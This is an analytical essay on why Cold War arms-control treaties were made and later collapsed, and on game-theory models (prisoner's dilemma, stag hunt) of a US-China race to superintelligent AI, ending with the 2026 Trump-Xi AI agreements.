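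Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* uses Russian archives and interviews to explain how Gorbachev came to hold his views. It argues that scientists and peace activists working across borders gave the closed Soviet system information and ideas, and at times played a crucial part in steering it towards moderate policies. The Soviet response to SDI is an example. In 1983 Velikhov led a critical review of Soviet proposals for laser defences, and the next year a group led by the physicist Roald Sagdeev and the military analyst Andrei Kokoshin recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a matching programme. Gorbachev later called missile defence "sheer fantasy" and phased out most of the Soviet programmes over the next two years.

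The scientists' advice did not immediately change Gorbachev's negotiating position. He told the Politburo in March 1986 to stop being afraid of SDI, but seven months later he let the Reykjavik summit fail over it. Some accounts credit Sakharov, who called publicly for a separate INF agreement in February 1987, but Savranskaya and Blanton think internal documents show that other people played a larger role. The scientists' influence also depended on who was in power. Velikhov's group was already meeting Americans in Moscow in November 1983, the month of the Soviet walkout. Von Hippel recalls that the Americans did not know whether the group had any influence until they learned that Velikhov was advising the new leader, Gorbachev (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021, *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3*).

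### Why February 1987?

Gorbachev had wanted limits since 1985, and the American missiles had been in Europe since 1983. In early 1987, however, waiting became riskier for Moscow. Yakovlev argued in a memorandum that the right was strong in Washington, that the scandal over arms sales to Iran had weakened the president, and that Moscow would get no treaty before Reagan left office unless it made a major new offer. He said little about Soviet security or SDI. He also wanted good news to offset the resumption of Soviet nuclear tests, due the next day.

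The deadline mattered only because Gorbachev wanted a treaty. Andropov's government had faced a deadline in 1983, when the American missiles were about to arrive, and had let it pass. SDI had also become less frightening by 1987, partly because Congress had restricted it to research and development and rejected the administration's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty. Gorbachev could show his generals that NATO was giving up missiles in return, but that does not explain why he accepted so much less than an equal exchange. He saw INF as a step towards a treaty to halve strategic weapons, which he hoped to sign with Reagan in 1988, but that treaty was not ready until 1991.

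## Why did the agreements come apart?

The INF Treaty lasted nearly 28 years after the Soviet Union dissolved, until the United States withdrew in 2019. SALT II and the ABM Treaty had already ended by then, and New START expired in 2026. The Partial Test Ban is the main agreement still in force. Each reading of the arms race predicts a different kind of collapse, so how the agreements ended offers another way to test the readings.

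### SALT II and the ABM Treaty

President Carter asked the Senate to set SALT II aside in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments said they would respect its limits. Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed", yet he kept to it for five years. In May 1986 he announced that American forces would no longer follow it, saying Moscow had broken it. His main charges were that the Soviet Union had tested two new types of land-based missile when SALT II allowed only one, and had encrypted the test-flight signals that other countries used for monitoring. Moscow said the second missile was a modernised version of an old one.

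In November the United States passed the SALT II ceiling of 1,320 by fitting cruise missiles to one more bomber. Moscow said it would stay within the limits for the time being, and neither side began a rapid buildup. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. The Pentagon officials who pressed the charges of violations had long disliked the treaty, so the charges may have been partly a pretext.

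In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He did not accuse Russia of cheating, but said the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, chiefly North Korea and Iran. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, and in May 2002 the two presidents agreed to cut each country's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. But the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, a 1993 treaty that had never entered into force. START II would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, a limit that SALT had failed to achieve.

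The United States later installed 44 interceptors against long-range missiles in Alaska and California. The ABM Treaty had allowed 100, but only around one site, and Washington wanted to cover the whole country. In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo, as Russia's answer to the US withdrawal from the treaty. He was speaking less than three weeks before an election, and the weapons' designers may have had their own reasons for building them.

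### The missile Russia denied

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the INF Treaty banned. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. The treaty let each side use a fixed launcher to test a cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to Daniel Coats, then the director of national intelligence, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher over a long distance, then from a mobile launcher over less than 500 kilometres. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned.

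Russia said the 9M729 had a range of 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister. It also argued that launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States denied this, but 16 days after leaving the treaty it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. It never published its full evidence on the 9M729, though its NATO allies endorsed its finding of a violation.

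The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Zagare (2021) writes in *Multilateral Arms Races* that American officials cited Russia's violations to justify leaving, but that their main strategic target was China. China had never joined the treaty, which kept the United States from basing comparable missiles in Asia. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. The timing supports Zagare's account, since Washington had tolerated Russia's violation for five years after making it public. In April 2024 the US Army took a launcher to the Philippines that can fire missiles of the range the treaty had banned.

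Russia had a similar complaint. In 2007 Putin said it would be hard to stay in the treaty while Russia's neighbours acquired missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having. But Russia could have withdrawn openly, as the United States did, though it would then have lost the benefit of continued American restraint. Instead it built the 9M729 in secret, which is what a government with prisoner's dilemma preferences would do.

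### The end of New START

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but said Russia would stay within the treaty's limits. *U.S.-Russia Arms Control Treaty Set to Expire*, a news brief from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), attributes Russia's halting of inspections to American military support for Ukraine. In March 2023, a senior diplomat said Moscow had also stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*. In the last full exchange of data, in September 2022, the United States had declared 1,420 warheads and Russia 1,549.

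In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, if Washington did the same. President Trump at first called this a good idea. By January he was saying "If it expires, it expires" and that he would get a better agreement with "a couple of other players", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that true arms control was impossible without China because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile". American opponents of the treaty also argued that it kept the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, as the Cyprus Mail reported in *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START* (2026).

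The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. Putin's offer did not restore the inspections he had suspended, so Washington would have been accepting a limit it could not fully check. That objection is reasonable in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but Rubio made a different one.

### Restraint without a treaty

Six days after New START expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, also describes reported talks in Abu Dhabi about a six-month informal understanding, which Russia confirmed and the United States did not. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, said his priorities were to count all Russian nuclear weapons, including the new types that Putin had presented as a reply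 to the end of the ABM Treaty, and to deal with the growth of China's arsenal. He added that the United States could put stored warheads back into service if the president ordered it.

Lavrov's policy is the conditional restraint that Schelling described in 1960, but it depends on each side knowing what the other has deployed. Both countries can add warheads to existing missiles without building anything a satellite would notice. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if both sides began adding warheads.

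Russia and the United States had not agreed on a replacement by the end of the year. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva said that Washington had not announced a direct increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to use stored warheads and refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons, according to Mamrov's *Gatilov* (2026), a report by a Russian state broadcaster. In September, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). In November, Russia and its allies formally expressed regret that nobody had put Russia's offer into effect, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026), another Russian state source.

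Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They set no timetable, and Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

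### Testing

The 1963 treaty has no expiry date, and neither the United States nor Russia has left it. The current dispute is about underground explosions, which the treaty permits. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests involved no nuclear explosions. Putin told officials to draft proposals for possible Russian nuclear explosions.

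The United States says that China carried out a 10-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020 and that Russia has also tested in secret. Such tests would have broken the zero-yield standard of the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force. A 10-ton explosion is 1/500 the size of the 5-kiloton underground tests that the scientists at Geneva hoped to detect in 1958. Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, argued in October 2026 that the treaty's monitoring system can't verify a standard that strict, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

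Visits to test sites could help settle the matter. CNN reported that the United States had discussed them with China, and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories instead. Chinese officials denied making that proposal. If Yeaw is right about the monitoring, suspicion alone could lead one government to resume testing even if the others had complied.

### Adding a third state

The models in the earlier sections have two players. Zagare extends the prisoner's dilemma to three. Suppose there are n states, and each one that refrains from arming pays a cost of 1 and creates a benefit of r, such as a lower risk of war. All n states share the benefit equally, whether they refrain or not. If k states refrain, each of them gets rk/n − 1, and each state that arms gets rk/n. With three states and r at 2, the payoffs are:

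| States that refrain | Payoff to each that refrains | Payoff to each that arms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A state that refrains pays 1 and gets back only 2/3 of a unit from its own restraint, so it always does better by arming. Yet two states would still gain from a treaty that the third ignored, because each would get 1/3 instead of 0. Zagare calls such a group a cooperative coalition. In general, m states can form one only if:

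m > n/r

With three states, a coalition of two therefore needs r to be above 1.5. Suppose r is only 1.4. If there were only two states, each would gain 0.4 from a treaty. Once there is a third state that keeps arming, each of the two gets 2.8/3 − 1, or about −0.07, and would be better off if both dropped the treaty. Their agreement has stopped being worthwhile even though neither has cheated or changed its costs and benefits. If the third state joined, they would each get 0.4 again.

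This resembles Rubio's position, but the model cannot be used to show that he was right. It treats the three states as equals, but China has an estimated 620 warheads (Choi, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*, 2026), while the United States and Russia reportedly have more than 5,000 each (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). It also assumes that a state that builds weapons is free riding on the others' restraint, whereas the American worry is that Chinese weapons are themselves a threat.

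Suppose the United States, worried about facing two rivals at once, insists on as many deployed warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia insists on equality with the United States. If China deploys 500 and Russia 1,550, the United States will want 2,050. Russia will then want 2,050 too, and the United States will want 2,550. No pair of limits can satisfy both countries while China has any deployed warheads. The problem disappears if the United States needs only enough surviving weapons to retaliate against both rivals, which is a much smaller demand.

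Trust is also harder to achieve with two rivals. In a stag hunt where the United States benefits from restraint only if the chance that both rivals will refrain is at least 50 percent, it must be about 71 percent sure of each, assuming their choices are independent.

A coalition can also offer the third state an incentive to join. In Zagare's example with r = 2, two states that refrain could offer the third a payoff of 5/3 to do the same. The third would gain 1/3 over the 4/3 it was getting, and the other two would each get 2/3, up from 1/3. He compares this with the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where Britain and the United States first agreed on a limit for battleships and then won over Japan, partly by letting it keep a newer ship and promising not to fortify some Pacific bases. At Geneva in 1927, the British and Americans could not agree on cruisers, and the conference failed.

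The United States has tried making China's participation a condition of limits with Russia. In 2020 China refused to join, and Russia demanded that Britain and France take part. Kimball proposes instead that the United States and Russia keep their own restraint and use it to press the others to freeze their launchers. The United States and Russia have fewer than 800 launchers each, and China has about 550.

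It is unclear what China would accept. In February its disarmament ambassador declined to join talks "at this stage" and said the two larger powers should cut first. But Trump said in November that Chinese officials had offered to stop building if he gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called hard to do. Such a cut would leave the United States with roughly five times as many warheads as China. If his account is accurate, the dispute is about terms, as in Fearon's bargaining model, and not a deadlock. Xi's statement at Shenzhen also left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Kimball thinks China is building because it fears a first strike. In that case, Beijing would value a promise of American restraint more if it covered missile defences.

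A treaty can survive even if some states stay outside it. France and China tested in the atmosphere after 1963, but neither superpower resumed its own atmospheric tests, since both gave up little by refraining while they could test underground. In Zagare's model, r is high when a state gives up little by refraining, and if r is greater than n, the state does better to refrain whatever the others do.

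### Which predictions held?

| Possible cause | SALT II | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Undetected gain** | Moscow disputed the charges | No | Yes, for several years | No proven case |
| **Lost trust** | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes, after the invasion of Ukraine |
| **Changed technology** | Cruise missiles on bombers | Better interceptors | Little | New Russian weapons |
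| **Changed aims** | A president who disliked the limits | Washington wanted a national defence | Both wanted missiles of this range | Washington wanted freedom to add warheads |
| **Third party** | No | North Korea and Iran | China | China |

Hidden cheating, the main danger in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, clearly mattered only in the INF case, and even there the United States stayed in the treaty for years after finding the banned missile. The end of the ABM Treaty best fits the deadlock prediction, because the United States came to want the missile defenses it had given up. A quarrel over Ukraine ended New START's inspections of nuclear forces, as a spiral theorist would expect. But the treaty's expiry had more to do with China, which none of the two-player models includes.

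One could object that none of this is strong evidence about the games of 1972 or 1987, because the Soviet Union had since disappeared, China had become a major nuclear power, and the officials who signed the treaties had retired. Even a sound agreement will probably end eventually. If there is a 3 percent chance each year of a change that makes a treaty no longer worth keeping, the treaty has only a 40 percent chance of lasting 30 years. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years and the INF Treaty 31, so on this view how long they lasted is better evidence about the parties' original preferences than the fact that they ended.

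The objection is strong for INF and New START, because the rival that mattered most was not a party to either. It is weaker for SALT II, which the United States abandoned seven years after signing, when it still faced the same opponent and the same weapons. It applies only partly to the ABM Treaty. Bush faced different enemies, but some officials in Washington, from Laird and Packard to Reagan, had wanted a national missile defence throughout the treaty's life.

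## Which game do current models find in the AI race?

Theorists of AI competition mostly use the same two-player games, with the United States and China as the players. They usually study the choice between pausing and racing towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Some write instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. T, R, P and S keep their meanings, with racing replacing arming and pausing replacing refraining.

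A government can own a warhead for decades without using it, but many researchers fear that an ASI could escape its developers' control once it exists and harm the country that built it as well as the rival. That possibility lowers T, the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if T exceeds R, the payoff when both hold back.

### How likely must disaster be?

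*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, works out when the danger changes the game. It makes these assumptions:

- Winning the race with an ASI under control is worth W, and losing to a rival who has one is worth −W.
- The winner loses control with probability p. This disaster is worth D, a large negative number, to both sides.
- If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Only the first ASI matters, because it can stop any later one.
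- If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0.

The four payoffs are then:

T = (1 − p)W + pD

R = 0

P = pD

S = −(1 − p)W + pD

W drops out of P because each side is as likely to win as to lose. R is always above P, and P is always above S, so the game depends on whether T is above or below zero. T equals zero when:

p = W/(W + |D|)

Below this value of p the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence would fail unless the chance of disaster was well above 50 percent. In this model, that is true only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

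With W at 1 and D at −9, the payoffs on either side of the line are:

| Chance of disaster | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt |

At 20 percent, neither side would want to build ASI if it were sure the other had stopped. But each would still race if it expected the other to, because racing would then yield −1.80 and pausing −2.60. The trust threshold is 0.8/(1.0 + 0.8), so each side has to be at least 44 percent confident that the other will pause for pausing to be its better choice.

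The threshold in this model is (1 − p)W/(p|D|). It is 90 percent when the chance of disaster is 11 percent, and falls to 11 percent when the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The post is right that an agreement becomes possible when the chance of disaster reaches 10 percent, but it would be fragile there, because just above that point a pause needs almost complete trust.

According to the post, the crossover does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a side cannot lose if it races alone or pauses with its rival. The payoff for losing does affect how much trust a pause requires. When the chance of disaster is 20 percent, lowering that payoff from −1 to −5 raises the trust threshold from 44 to 71 percent. If losing is only half as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a deadlock when the chance of disaster is below about 3 percent, because the average result of a race is then better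 than no ASI.

Governments act on the danger they perceive, and Washington and Beijing may judge it differently. If Washington puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent and Beijing at 5 percent, Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington, if it knows this, will race too. A leader's private stakes could also differ from the country's. One reader of the post objected that for someone in power today, ASI might mean living indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If that made winning as good as disaster is bad, the crossover would rise to 50 percent.

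### Prisoner's dilemmas with and without the danger

The best-known paper on the other side also finds two games, despite its title. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, let each country develop AGI either at a baseline speed or at an accelerated speed that neglects safety. One country is certain to get there. It receives A, the other receives a smaller amount, B, and both pay a cost, c, if either has accelerated. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. The expected gain from accelerating alone, before counting the danger, is:

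g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If g is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it is what they call a coordination game, with the payoffs of a stag hunt. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20 percent, which makes g 2.4. If the cost c is 1, both countries accelerate. If c is 4, each would rather they both keep to the baseline, and the trust threshold g/c is 60 percent.

In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. If each country fixes its speed at the start, restraint is an equilibrium when the extra income from going slowly exceeds:

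(g − c) × h/(1 − h)

With g at 2.4 and c at 1, this is 0.16 if h is 10 percent and 1.4 if h is 50 percent. Governments that expect AGI soon therefore have less reason to hold back. Going slowly also seems unlikely to bring in more money than accelerating alone, unless hasty products caused costly accidents.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, cooperation means building AGI carefully, and one country still gets it first. The countries have no option to pause, so these results do not show that a pause would work.

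*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a formal prisoner's dilemma that leaves disaster out of the payoffs. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. Work on alignment, which keeps AI systems to their users' intentions, slows capability growth. Each country therefore cuts this work to the minimum, whatever the other does.

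Whether the result is a prisoner's dilemma depends on ψ, which they require only to be above zero. Suppose a country reaches a capability of 10 by racing and 6 by being careful:

| Rivalry (ψ) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | −3 | −5 | −9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Deadlock |

When ψ is below 1, each country values its own progress more than it minds its rival's, so both prefer a race to mutual care. Under the formula, they have a reason to want an agreement only if ψ is above 1. Catalini and colleagues leave out disaster because they think governments fear immediate defeat more than a future loss of control. That may describe how officials think, but it assumes an answer to the main question in dispute. With ψ at 1.5, the countries' prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt if both expected to lose more than 4 whenever either raced.

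### What would the winner get?

The case for racing usually rests on the idea that the first country to build ASI would dominate the rest. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this idea for the sake of argument and try to show that it counts against racing:

1. ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, strong enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. If it didn't, coming second would be tolerable and nobody would need to race.
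2. States are rational, care most about survival and understand what ASI would do.
3. A rival that saw an ASI project nearing completion would therefore fear for its existence. It might attack the data centres or steal the model, so racing risks war.
4. A system able to defeat the great powers' armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control. It would also have to improve very quickly to give such an advantage, which would leave little time to develop controls.
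5. Whoever controlled the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end American democracy.
6. Both states therefore prefer mutual restraint to building ASI alone, and would race only if they expected the other to. This is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

The third step adds a danger that the LessWrong model leaves out, that war could start before anyone has built an ASI. Katzke and Futerman think this war can be avoided only if the rival doesn't understand what ASI means, doesn't find out about the project, or thinks it could win the race itself. In the first case, there is nobody to race against. They consider secrecy unlikely for a project of that size, and a rival that expects to win must be so close behind that neither side can spare time for safety.

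The sixth step is the weakest. The earlier dangers make T worse, but a state that cares most about survival might still see lasting superiority as the only real safety. And the fifth danger matters only to leaders who would mind having that much power.

Katzke and Futerman's example shows how much trust might be necessary. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If Washington considers both results equally bad, it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident of Chinese restraint. They argue that inspections can be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. But the trust needed also depends on how much worse it is to pause alone than to race, and pausing alone is worse if ASI would give the other side a decisive military advantage.

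They are more optimistic than Coe and Vaynman about inspection itself. An ASI project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and its training computers could be kept separate from those that run ordinary military AI, so inspectors would learn few other secrets. They acknowledge that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or train with much less computing power.

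### Leaders and laggards

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets the winner's advantage, W, vary and allows one country to be ahead. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1 and shares in the benefits if W is smaller. If the winner loses control, both countries lose C. A country that races gains speed but has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins. Pausing removes that risk but gives up the speed. The pause is temporary, so one country still eventually reaches ASI.

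They find four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. With W at 1 and little uncertainty (0.1 on their scale), their formulas give these worlds for different values of C:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
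|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| 75% | Below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | – | Above 3.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | – | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

For two equal countries with C at 5, T is 0.08, R is 0.50, P is −0.33 and S is −0.43. This is a stag hunt with a trust threshold of only about 20 percent. The threshold is low partly because a country that pauses alone still wins 18 percent of the time, so it gives up less by pausing than it does in the LessWrong model.

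A lead makes the leader more inclined to pause and the laggard more inclined to race. If both pause, the leader will probably win safely later, so it has little reason to take risks. The laggard will probably lose if both pause, and racing is its best chance to overtake. If the leader's chance of winning is 90 percent and C is 2, the leader pauses even though it knows the laggard will race.

A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the Trust range for equal countries starts at 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect on the Trust range, and it also lowers the start of Safe Harmony from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI. But in their formulas somebody always wins, and greater uncertainty only makes speed matter less. The model therefore does not show what governments would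 do if they thought ASI might be impossible.

The 15 percent risk is their reading of surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is often nearer 5 percent. At a 5 percent risk, Trust for equal countries would start at 2.9. They conclude that competition still dominates, but that growing concern about losing control is bringing a moratorium closer to each country's own interest.

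### If the rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe stops mattering once a race has begun. If the rival is going to deploy AGI anyway, a country faces the same catastrophe whether it races or waits, so only the prize affects its choice. The LessWrong model gives the same result if one compares only P with S, because the difference between them is (1 − p)W, which does not contain D.

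This produces what Tan calls a "suicide region", in which both countries rationally deploy a system even though each expects to lose by doing so. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The remedies are to share the prize, which reduces the reason to be first, or to penalize whoever deploys an unsafe system, since a penalty that falls on only one side does not cancel out.

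This analysis, like the British memorandum on the Seistan railway, leaves out the case in which neither side builds. Tan defends the omission by distinguishing a race under way from the decision to start one, which Abraham and colleagues studied. The disagreement is about whether two governments already racing can still stop together. If they can, the payoffs T and R matter again, as does the size of the disaster.

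The cancellation also requires that a second racer add no danger. If two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, a country can reduce the risk by pausing alone. In a reply to readers, the LessWrong post's author noted that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, pausing might be the best choice whatever the rival did.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in a single round both choose sabotage. The incentives to compete grow stronger when Root adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, or the option of a preemptive strike. Repeating the game also strengthens these incentives, although Axelrod had seen repetition as the way out of a prisoner's dilemma. Conditions for cooperation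 appear only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

### What does a pause leave each side?

The LessWrong model gives a mutual pause a value of zero. A government might value it less if it gave up new medicines, or more if it expected to build a safe ASI later. If the value is v, the game becomes a stag hunt when p is above:

(W − v)/(W + |D|)

With W at 1 and D at −9, the crossover is 13 percent if v is −0.3 and 5 percent if v is 0.5. A pause with a negative payoff can also create a deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race to a pause. If v is −0.3, this happens when the chance of disaster is below about 3 percent.

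The value of a pause may also change while it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause during which both countries stop improving their AI but computing power keeps growing. A country that cheats in the second year therefore catches up faster than one that cheats in the first.

The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, with 3.2 for racing alone (T), 2.5 for each side if both pause (R), 1.0 for each if both race (P) and 0.6 for pausing alone (S). They already include a risk of disaster of 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and the same formulas produce a stag hunt if the risk from a single racer is above 34 percent.

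A pause can still hold in this prisoner's dilemma if each side can detect a secret project in time to restart its own. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to remove the expected gain from cheating. The cheat then has a 32 percent chance of getting P, the payoff when both race, and a 68 percent chance of getting T, the payoff for racing alone. The expected payoff is 2.5, the same as from complying. But the less time there is to respond, the more intensive the monitoring must be, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than the pause is worth.

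In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive when the follower needs less than 6.9 months to catch up. The follower needs 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 after two years. The pause can therefore last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling the cost means the countries never agree to pause.

The time available also depends on how close the rivals are. If the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no pause is possible at Gan's baseline cost. The exact dates depend on invented payoffs, but the problem would remain with different payoffs. Unless monitoring gets cheaper or the pause becomes more valuable, an agreement that is safe to sign may become unsafe to keep, even if neither country has cheated.

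## Does the conduct of Washington, Beijing and the AI companies fit any of these games?

The models can produce any of the games, depending on how likely a government thinks a disaster is and what it expects to gain by winning. No archive yet shows what American or Chinese leaders privately believe about either question. But in 2026 Trump and Xi met three times, and the leading AI companies argued in public about slowing down, so there is a record of what each side asked for, what it refused and the reasons it gave.

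### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reported that both leaders wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought the visit had made the two governments' talks on AI more practical. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new channels for dialogue would achieve.

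The September meeting produced more definite results. Shortly before Xi came to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the American summary of the talks on 24 September. The summary announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

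Two days after the talks, Trump ruled out anything more ambitious. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also did not want to work with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He spoke first of "any military decisions"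 and then of "major" operations, so the scope of the pledge is unclear.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is less detailed. It reports Xi's calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Neither Bessent's account of Shenzhen nor Xinhua's mentions a session of the new dialogue or any exchange of testing methods.

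Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They do not limit what either country develops, and they have no verification or enforcement. The closest Cold War equivalent is the 1963 hotline.

Such a channel could still be valuable. According to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), one open question before the September talks was how to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose that four serious AI incidents a year spread from one country's systems to the other's, and that each has a 5 percent chance of being mistaken for an attack. Over five years, the chance of at least one such mistake is 64 percent. If the channel cuts the risk per incident to 1 percent, that chance falls to 18 percent.

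But governments would want to avoid fighting over an accident whether they were in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock. The agreements cover how each side uses AI, while the games in dispute are about whether to build it. Bessent made the same distinction when he said that the military pledge had nothing to do with the competition.

### Would Washington accept a limit?

Trump explained his refusal more openly than most Cold War leaders did. When a reporter asked him on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation might be necessary, but attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" and said they were about things that would not happen.

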